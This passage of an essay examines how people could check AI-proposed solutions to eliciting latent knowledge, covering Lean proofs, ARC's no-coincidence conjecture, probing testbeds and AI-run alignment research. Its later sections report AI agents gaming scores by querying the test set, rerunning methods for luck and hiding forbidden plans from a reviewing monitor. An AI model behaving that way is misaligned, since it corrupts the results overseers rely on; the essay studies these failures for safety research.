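Most of the missed errors described above were mistakes in long mathematical proofs, and a computer can find many of those. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically, once somebody has written the proof in the program's formal language. OpenAI and Anthropic both use one called Lean. If an AI system's solution to worst-case ELK came with a Lean proof, nobody would have to trust the system that wrote it or worry that tired referees had missed a mistake in the proof. People would still have to decide whether the theorem was the one they needed.

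### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem, and a proof. Lean checks that each step of the proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps, so an author can't skip a step by saying that it follows from "standard arguments". An author can still leave a gap by writing "sorry", or assume an extra axiom, but a human checker can search for both. She then has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with what she wanted to know.

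This is a large gain when the statement is short and its terms are familiar. In 2013, Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His proof needed repairs and eventually ran to more than 500 pages. A formal version had passed its check by 10 November 2026, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. Anyone who trusts Lean can now check one sentence about odd numbers and primes instead of reading the 500 pages.

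Formal proofs have also become much easier to produce. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic said it could do the same work in 30 hours. Quanta Magazine describes Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks as full of errors, but independent experts were satisfied when a start-up, Axiom Math, formalised a huge algebraic geometry textbook that autumn. So the effort of writing a proof in Lean is no longer a strong reason to do without one.

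### When Lean proves something else

Lean doesn't check whether a formal proof matches the argument that somebody wrote in English. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example using the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are at least zero, even though x − 1 is negative when x is 0. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance is no evidence that the original proof was right.

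They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. At one point the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives of another quantity, but the nearest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean version proves less than the paper claims. Bastounis and colleagues don't say that the paper's proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

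A mismatch of this kind inside the proof might not matter much to someone deciding whether to use an ELK strategy. If the Lean theorem states what they need, the strategy works even if the English explanation is wrong. A mismatch in the main statement would be much worse. Suppose the English version guarantees an honest reporter "for every predictor that training could produce", but the Lean version adds the condition that the predictor uses human concepts. That condition would assume away a central difficulty, and Lean would still accept the proof.

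A theorem can also be trivially true because nothing meets its conditions. For example, "every predictor that meets these conditions has an honest reporter" is true if no such predictor exists. A checker can guard against this by asking for a second Lean proof that at least one realistic example meets the conditions, but she would still have to judge whether the example is realistic.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical English is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can translate every text faithfully. Their result doesn't prevent a careful person from checking one short statement, which is all she would need to do for a formal solution to ELK if somebody could write the statement.

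### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and readers soon found errors in the release. A family can contain a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The release claimed some very well-known results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

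About a third of the results have Lean proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a figure from OpenAI's repository of about 42% of the main results. The two figures may count different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs after the release. If each family has one main result, 42% is about 156 results, and more than 200 others have only ordinary written proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

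OpenAI withdrew the three faulty manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. OpenAI's repairs to the other 14 dealt with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Lean would reject a step with the wrong sign, or a theorem that lacks a hypothesis its proof needs, but it can't check whether a citation is fair or whether the theorem was worth proving.

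Nobody seems to have published a list of the results that outside mathematicians have confirmed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof would at least let such a reader know that the result was true, provided he could read the statement.

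Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had chosen some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae says that OpenAI didn't answer when asked about this. In ordinary mathematics, an odd choice of question usually does no harm. But an AI system working on ELK could choose a theorem that was true, provable and slightly easier than the real problem, and people reading the proof would have to notice the difference.

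### Could anyone write down the theorem?

A theorem proving that a method solves worst-case ELK would have to show that the method meets ARC's conditions on compute, performance and honesty for every predictor that ordinary training could produce. Compute and prediction error already have mathematical definitions. To make "every predictor that training could produce" precise, researchers could replace it with "every possible setting of the network's parameters", but this might include so many strange networks that the theorem would be false. Honesty is harder to define, because researchers haven't settled on a definition of what a model knows. The theorem would also need a formal way to refer to the diamond itself rather than footage of it.

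Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that people can write formal statements about a version of ELK that leaves out the mismatch of concepts. An AI system could prove many more theorems of this kind, and Lean could check them, but none would show how to find the diamond in a predictor that has no variable for it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to address that difficulty with mechanistic anomaly detection, which relies on explanations of a model's behavior. If a developer could explain exactly why a predictor forecasts footage of a diamond in ordinary cases, she could ask whether the same explanation applied when a new plan led to such a forecast. ARC once described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally.

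### Arguments that are weaker than proofs

ARC's explanations would be heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity without proving what it is. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if signals A and B are both 1, and each is 1 half the time. If nobody has pointed out a connection between them, it is reasonable to presume they are independent and estimate that the circuit outputs 1 a quarter of the time. The estimate rises to a half if someone then shows that B always equals A, or falls to zero if they show that B is always the opposite of A.

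*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) looks for a general procedure that takes a circuit and a list of such arguments and returns an estimate. This procedure could handle very rare events better than testing can. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ random tests, far more than anyone could run, but an argument about the circuit's structure can sometimes do it quickly. The paper also suggests that studying the structure helps explain why the probability is what it is.

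New information can overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof. The estimate of a quarter was reasonable only until someone noticed the connection between A and B. So even if a computer could confirm that an AI system had applied every argument on its list correctly, people checking the work would still want to know whether the list left out something important.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

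In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned part of this idea into a precise mathematical statement in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's remark that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's version is about reversible circuits, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs.

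Let C be a reversible circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), such that:

- for every C that has the property P(C), there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1;
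- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

P(C) would be an outrageous coincidence if the circuit scrambled its input at random. When n = 10, 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros, and each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ended in ten zeros. On average 1,024 of them would do so, and the chance that none did would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. In general the chance is about e^(−2ⁿ).

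But some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and π could be a description of the flips. The conjecture is, in effect, that every circuit with the property has some reason for it that fits into a short string, and that V can recognise all these reasons while rejecting nearly all random circuits.

V's acceptance is evidence that a circuit has the property, but V can accept circuits that lack it. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ strings of the remaining bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing a string that also ends in n zeros, so the circuit has the property about 37% of the time. V must accept the circuits that have it, and the only structure V can use is that the first n bits don't change. ARC concludes that V would accept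 such circuits in general, including the roughly 63% that lack the property.

### Was that the right theorem to prove?

ARC's first attempt at the conjecture shows how a formal statement can fail to serve its purpose. It used circuits with one output bit and counted it as a coincidence if a circuit always output 1. But for some natural kinds of random circuit, most circuits give the same output whatever the input, so always outputting 1 is not a coincidence. For kinds of circuit that do behave randomly, V could ignore π, run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if every output was 1. If ARC had asked an AI system to prove that version, the system might have found this trick and written a correct Lean proof from which nobody would have learned anything about explanations.

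The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns that a clever trick might make the present version of the conjecture trivial too, in which case ARC would want to change the statement. The conjecture also depends on the assumption that random reversible circuits hardly ever have the property. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thinks this is very likely true but says that ARC would probably have to abandon the conjecture if it were false.

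Lean would help catch smaller mistakes. To show that it is hard to decide whether a circuit has the property, ARC converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one and claims that the new circuit has the property exactly when some input makes the old one output 1. In fact, the new circuit has the property exactly when no input does this, because such an input would leave the final zeros unchanged, which violates the property. Lean would not accept a proof of the claim as written. The mistake is easy to correct, and ARC's conclusion still holds.

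An AI system could in principle submit a proof or disproof of the whole conjecture to Lean, since every term in it has a mathematical definition. But the Alignment Research Center thinks that, if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. Nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property purely by chance, however unlikely that is. A proof in Lean would presumably face the same obstacle.

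Disproving the conjecture would also be extremely difficult. It is a much weaker version of the claim that NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a circuit never outputs 1, there is a short proof of that fact. If NP = coNP and few random circuits have the property, ARC's conjecture is true. So under that condition on random circuits, disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ, which is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

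AI systems could still prove conditional results, and Lean could check them. For example, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) uses a plausible extra assumption to strengthen the conjecture. Lean could confirm that the stronger version follows, but not that the assumption is true.

An AI system might also propose a particular V. ARC thinks it is realistic to find one that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. People would then test the proposal by looking for circuits that have the property for a reason V can't recognise. This closely resembles ARC's builder-breaker game, except that the breaker could supply a Lean proof that her circuits have the property. Her case would then be much harder for the builder to dispute, but she would still have to show that no short advice makes V accept.

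### From circuits to honest reports

Even a proof of the conjecture would fall far short of solving ELK. The table lists what else ARC's approach would need.

| Step | Can people state it formally yet? | What they would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising circuits have short explanations | Yes, in the conjecture | Whether the statement captures the idea |
| Trained networks have explanations too | In part | Whether networks resemble the circuits |
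| Developers can find the explanations at reasonable cost | For particular methods | Whether a method will work on larger networks |
| An explanation shows when a forecast looks good for the wrong reason | No | What counts as the same reason |
| The reporter answers about the diamond rather than the evidence for it | No | Which part of the explanation concerns the diamond |

The third step is hard partly because an explanation can exist without anyone being able to find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters could be scrambled in the same way, nobody could recover an explanation from the finished network. According to one researcher at the Alignment Research Center, speaking only for himself, the center plans to avoid this problem by watching the network during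 training and recording each new piece of structure as it forms.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, discusses the last step in the comments on *Returning to ARC*. He says that a developer could use ARC's tools to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if she investigated, though the tools would never report that a model "is trying to take over". The estimate should jump when the model starts trying to take over, unless no investigation would reveal the attempt.

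She could then ask about a more thorough investigation, carried out with all the AI systems switched off. Christiano thinks that being able to answer such questions would achieve most of what people want, though it would be "still far from bulletproof". He says somebody eventually has to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of what people observe rather than to the observations. In the SmartVault, that means referring to the diamond rather than to the footage. So after years of formal work, the part that distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator still has no definition.

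### What "mechanistic" means

ARC's goal of outperforming random sampling is based on its matching sampling principle. The principle is roughly that for any type of network, there is a "mechanistic" method that does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that type. ARC has an algorithm that often outperforms random sampling on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, with random parameters and inputs.

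The same Alignment Research Center researcher gives an example from number theory. Score each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose, using invented figures, that you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 60. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are like the ones you checked, so it divides 60 by 1,000 and estimates 0.06. A mechanistic method might presume that scores are +1 and −1 equally often and are unrelated to each other. Under that presumption, the scores you checked give no information about the others, so the method divides 60 by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000006.

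Because the method does not generalise from tested cases, it would be useful against a deceptive model, which may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. But ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". An AI system could produce an estimator with a Lean proof that it beats sampling, and people would still have to decide whether the estimator was mechanistic, which is the property that was supposed to make it safe.

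A comment on *Returning to ARC* suggests how such a decision might go wrong. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of very small ones, would be a huge milestone. The commenter claims to have done this with a private tool and posts a summary written by Fable, an AI model. According to the summary, the accuracy calculated from the parameters of a 432-parameter network is 0.953019, which exactly matches the accuracy measured by random sampling.

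A match to six decimal places may not confirm the claim, because random samples have errors of their own. With a million samples, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.0002. To expect agreement that close, the commenter would need hundreds of billions of samples. With fewer, the most likely explanation is that both figures came from the same sample, in which case the method may have accounted for errors already in its data instead of predicting them. The claim may still be right, but readers can't tell that from the summary calling the match a "certificate".

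### Objections to ARC's approach

Some of ARC's critics doubt that explanations would include what matters. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one critic points out that a method with limited resources has to choose what to explain. It would have to explain scheming reliably, even when scheming doesn't affect the model's performance in training, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it. The critic couldn't see how to get such a method. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most of the questions raised, but wasn't sure the critic would find them comforting.

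Another objection is that formal work may hide the difficult question inside a definition. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that whether an AI system follows somebody's intentions depends on the person, the situation and the effects on others, so the network's parameters can't settle it. Researchers replace all this with a term such as "reward function" or "catastrophe detector", then reason rigorously about the term. This seems a stronger objection to ARC's wider plan than to ELK, because ARC limited ELK to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which doesn't depend on what its owner wants. But the commenter's warning still applies to any formal definition of "the diamond", since a proof can be correct even if the definition it uses doesn't match the actual diamond.

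Others object mainly to the scale of ARC's ambitions. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted ARC to test and improve the assumptions behind particular kinds of analysis rather than aim for a universal theory. A reply on behalf of ARC called this probably the best critique of the agenda since work on heuristic explanations began. Another critic, who wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, spent about three months at ARC after criticising the agenda and later wrote that he had been partly wrong about it.

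The ARC researcher who described the training plan says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, an advantage of having made its claims precise.

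ARC already uses AI systems extensively in this research. Christiano writes that they can increasingly automate ARC's "technical work", and in 2026 ARC was looking for someone to lead that automation. He is less hopeful about conceptual research by AI systems, which he warns may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. He also warns that people may struggle to understand AI solutions in unfamiliar areas quickly enough to trust them. Partly for this reason, he still wants people to do much of the thinking in advance.

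## Can experiments on test models stand in for a check of the worst case?

Experimenters don't have to define the diamond if they build a small world and put the diamond in it themselves. They then use a method to predict where the diamond is from a model's outputs or internals, and count how often the prediction is right. A model or dataset built for this purpose is a testbed. If an AI system proposes an ELK method, people can run it on a testbed and get a score without following the argument for the method.

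### Alice, Bob and a vault written in Python

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to make one particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the model should accept 59 as the sum of 34 and 25 for Alice, but for Bob it should accept only a sum whose first digit is one too high, which here is 69. They used 12 tasks and eight base models, producing 96 quirky models.

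They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to detect either the right answer or the answer the model is about to give. Both would fit the training data, because Alice's answers are right, but they would give different results on Bob's prompts, which are not used in training. This is a small-scale version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, except that the experimenters know the right answer to every question.

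In the most demanding test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe trained this way scored 0.79. Probes trained to follow Bob's mistakes scored 0.53 and probes trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the best kind recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions didn't get harder between training and testing.

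Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues propose a rule for choosing a layer without using labels from Bob's prompts, though they arrived at it after seeing which layers worked.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns ARC's vault into short computer programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list containing an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code that may add, remove or replace things. The program then takes three measurements: whether anything in the vault shines like a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive.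 A hard rock left in the vault passes the hardness measurement, and the protector has rewritten the other two so that they are always positive.

A model learns to predict the measurements, as the SmartVault's predictor learned to predict footage. The method being tested gets some programs so simple that tampering never happens. It also gets a larger set in which a tenth of the programs are fakes, with no labels showing which. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random real example above a random fake.

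One of the more successful methods starts from programs in which the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with one measurement and missed another, so the method trains a probe to recognise what such programs have in common. The method beat simple methods on the diamond programs and on two other datasets. On a fourth dataset, where the task is to tell whether a function is correct or merely passes its tests, no method closed much of the gap to a model trained on the true labels. The method depends on failed tampering leaving traces that resemble those of successful tampering, so a breaker in ARC's game could propose a case in which the thief's tampering never fails.

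Roger and colleagues call the diamond programs their least realistic dataset, and warn that a method might succeed there by using patterns that don't occur elsewhere. They write in the main text that every method fell well short of the model trained on true labels on this dataset, but in their summary table four methods come close.

### Newer tests

More recent experiments use different models and tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internals, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

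*AgentDecept* (2026) tested whether probes can detect an AI agent falsifying its work, and reports the highest recent score, an AUROC of 0.979. But anyone using the probe has to choose a threshold for raising the alarm. At a threshold that gives a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. An agent that takes 50 neutral turns would set off one false alarm on average at the 2% threshold.

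That experiment also differs from ELK in which model the probe read. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of what they had done. The score therefore measures how well GLM's activations reflect Gemini's visible behaviour, not what Gemini knew.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual datasets make elicitation methods look better than they are. They built harder ones to test this:

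- They added a distraction to school mathematics problems, such as a character who agrees with one of two solutions, extra punctuation, or a change of tense.
- They trained methods on sets where 99% or 100% of the computer commands were safe, then asked them to pick out malicious ones.
- They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether a method would become less confident about the opinions.

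No method did reliably well on any of the three. If the data contained two competing features, most methods found the one more prominent to the model, even when the prompt specified the other. Combining several methods helped somewhat.

### Contrast-consistent search

Canavan and colleagues' finding about prominent features repeats an older lesson. In 2022, Collin Burns and three colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find what a model knows without using any labels, and so without training on people's mistakes. CCS turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and trains a probe on the model's activations for both. If the probe gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises

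(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 for everything. A probe that tracks the truth keeps both terms low. Across ten varied datasets, CCS did better than prompting the model directly.

But a probe can satisfy both without tracking the truth. For example, a prompt might ask whether 91 is prime and mention that Carol thinks it is. Carol is wrong, because 91 is 7 × 13.

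| What the probe tracks | p⁺ ("Yes, 91 is prime") | p⁻ ("No, 91 is not prime") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol's opinion | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that arbitrary features can also give zero loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, the loss is zero if p⁺ is 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and p⁻ is the opposite. In their experiments, CCS and similar methods often picked out some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future unsupervised methods to have trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

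CCS can still find the truth despite the proof, because a simple probe can't represent every property of a question, and truth may well be the most prominent consistent feature in many datasets. The ten good results were evidence that CCS does find the truth in some cases, but not that it would do so when a human observer's opinion is more prominent than the truth, which is the case that matters for ELK. ARC had already suspected that a bad reporter could pass consistency checks.

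On the quirky models, CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the most demanding test, compared with 75% for the best probe trained with labels. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on unlabelled examples of every kind, as its inventors intended, it recovered only 15%. Encouragingly, it rarely switched to following Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues also compared their probes with random ones. CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so experimenters decide that afterwards, and Fabien Roger had found that some probes with random weights score well once that choice is made.

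Roger published his doubts within a few months, and the proof followed a year after the original paper. That is quick for conceptual research, and the method was precise enough for critics to test and analyse. But anyone who adopted CCS because of its scores would still have relied on it for a year before the proof appeared, even though the proof is only a few lines long.

Later unsupervised methods have a similar limit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent with each other and that a model can predict from one another. The paper includes a test designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems is always the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. The location of the diamond might be just as hard to elicit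 from a predictor whose concepts differ from ours.

### When AI systems run the experiments

In April 2026, CCS turned up again in a method that AI agents had put together. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem that imitates people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A small model labels some data and makes mistakes. The agents have to find a way to train a larger model on those labels so that it does better than its teacher. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

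(trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on true labels − weak teacher).

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a model trained on true labels were right 80% of the time, a method that was right 75% of the time would score 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to pick the better of two replies in a dataset of chat preferences, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days and 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. On new subjects, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in Import AI (2026). But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't elicited the model's judgements well enough.

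The figure of 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their results on the test data. An agent would also find the five test examples it was least sure of, change one prediction at a time, and learn the correct label from whether the score rose. On the coding problems, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be wrong, or ran the code. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

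The method that used CCS scored 0.93. It compared the direction that CCS found inside the larger model with the weak teacher's labels, and trained mainly on examples where the two agreed. Farquhar and colleagues' proof still applies to the CCS step, but nobody could tell that from the score. The agents' task was to do well on this dataset, and CCS can help with that, so using it wasn't a mistake. But anyone who wanted to use the same method for ELK would need to know about the proof.

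Wen and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than proposing them would have. This directly supports Leike's view of checking, at least for ideas that come with a score. The team expects ideas to be harder to understand and verify if training rewards only results. They also argue that a general solution to the problem the agents worked on would let AI systems start on problems that have no score. But three datasets can't establish that a solution is general, so somebody would have to determine that another way before relying on it.

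Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour:

- flattering users;
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training;
- obeying instructions hidden in data;
- seeking power;
- deceiving people;
- making claims that a source doesn't support;
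- social bias;
- revealing private information;
- gaming a stated goal;
- hiding uncertainty.

For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score on each of three to five benchmarks. The score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any one fraction is zero.

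The researchers kept another benchmark hidden for each failure. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly held up in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations and talks to the model for several turns. When agents had only one benchmark to work on, the results didn't generalise.

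Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, each with a paper on at least one of the failures, to spend up to eight hours on an idea, and received 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would typically look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

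A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, an agent re-ran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. In ten, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a method that the researchers reported. The count includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

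Experiments can also miss side effects. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues give results for ten runs, and the model's ability to follow instructions fell in all of them, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Each fall was within its margin of error, so every method passed. If the methods had no real effect and the runs were independent, scores would fall in all ten only about once in 1,000 times. A worst-case ELK solution must leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, so people checking one would need larger tests and would have to consider the results of all the runs together.

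Deception is the failure closest to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the model states something it knows to be false. But the benchmarks score deception on questions where the graders know the facts. Chen and colleagues give ELK as an example of a problem they did not attempt because no public benchmark measures success at it.

### From a high score to every predictor

Suppose an AI system proposes an ELK method that works on all 96 quirky models. If those models were a random sample of all the systems the method would be used on, a checker could be 95% confident that the method fails on less than about 3% of them, since 0.97⁹⁶ is about 0.05. More tests would lower that figure but never bring it to zero, and ARC's standard allows no failures. The 96 models also aren't a random sample. They come from eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, while the claim covers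 much larger systems that nobody has built.

Even with a larger sample, the experimenters can only plant mistakes that they can recognise. The table compares three reporters for a vault in a testbed. The first imitates the observer whose errors the experimenters planted, and the second imitates the experimenters.

| Case | Where the diamond is | Imitates the planted observer | Imitates the experimenters | Direct translator |
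|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that everyone notices | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft that only the experimenters understand | Gone | "Safe" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Theft that would fool the experimenters too | Gone | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Gone" |

A testbed can contain the first two kinds of theft. A method that avoids the planted observer's mistakes scores perfectly on both, whether it has produced a direct translator or a simulator of someone better informed than that observer. Only the third kind distinguishes the translator from the simulator, and the experimenters can't label it correctly.

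Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments aren't practical in subjects where human experts struggle, because nobody would have the right answers to score against. Their design follows an approach called sandwiching, in which experts know more than the model and the people supplying the labels know less. The method being tested may use only those people's labels, and the experts then score the result. A worst-case solution also has to work when nobody knows enough to do that scoring.

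Experimenters could still learn something by planting a series of increasingly well-informed observers and testing whether a method keeps working. A method that did equally well against all of them would deserve more trust than one tested against a single weak observer. But such a trend can mislead, as do results for the penalty on slow reporters when people test it only on small predictors.

Failing scores are much more informative than passing ones, since a single failure refutes a worst-case claim. Canavan and colleagues' datasets would refute such a claim for the methods they tested even if real data were easier. So people could reasonably require an AI researcher to run its proposal on every available testbed before anyone reads its argument. They could also build new testbeds from ARC's old counterexamples, with AI agents doing most of the engineering.

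### What people still have to argue

If experiments could do all the checking, people would design a set of tests, let AI agents invent alignment methods, and accept any that passed, without anyone having to judge a difficult argument.

A general objection, dating from 2024, is that this plan turns back into the one it was meant to replace. It goes as follows.

1. The agents' search, the tests and the rule for accepting a method together make up one procedure for producing AI systems.
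2. People wrote that procedure, even though agents fill in the details.
3. To trust it as much as they would trust an alignment method that people designed in the usual way, they need a reason to think that an unsafe system wouldn't pass.
4. The test results can't supply that reason, because the question is what the results show.

People therefore still have to do the assurance work. Limiting how hard the agents may search doesn't remove that work, because people would then need an argument that the limit is strict enough.

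Chen and colleagues give an example of such an argument. They believe that a gain on the hidden benchmark reflects a real change in behaviour because the agents never saw the benchmark, the operating system kept its data out of reach, and a monitor read the agents' code. People came up with these reasons, and they are good ones. But Wen and colleagues also took care to make their tests hard to cheat, and they still encountered tricks that none of them had foreseen.

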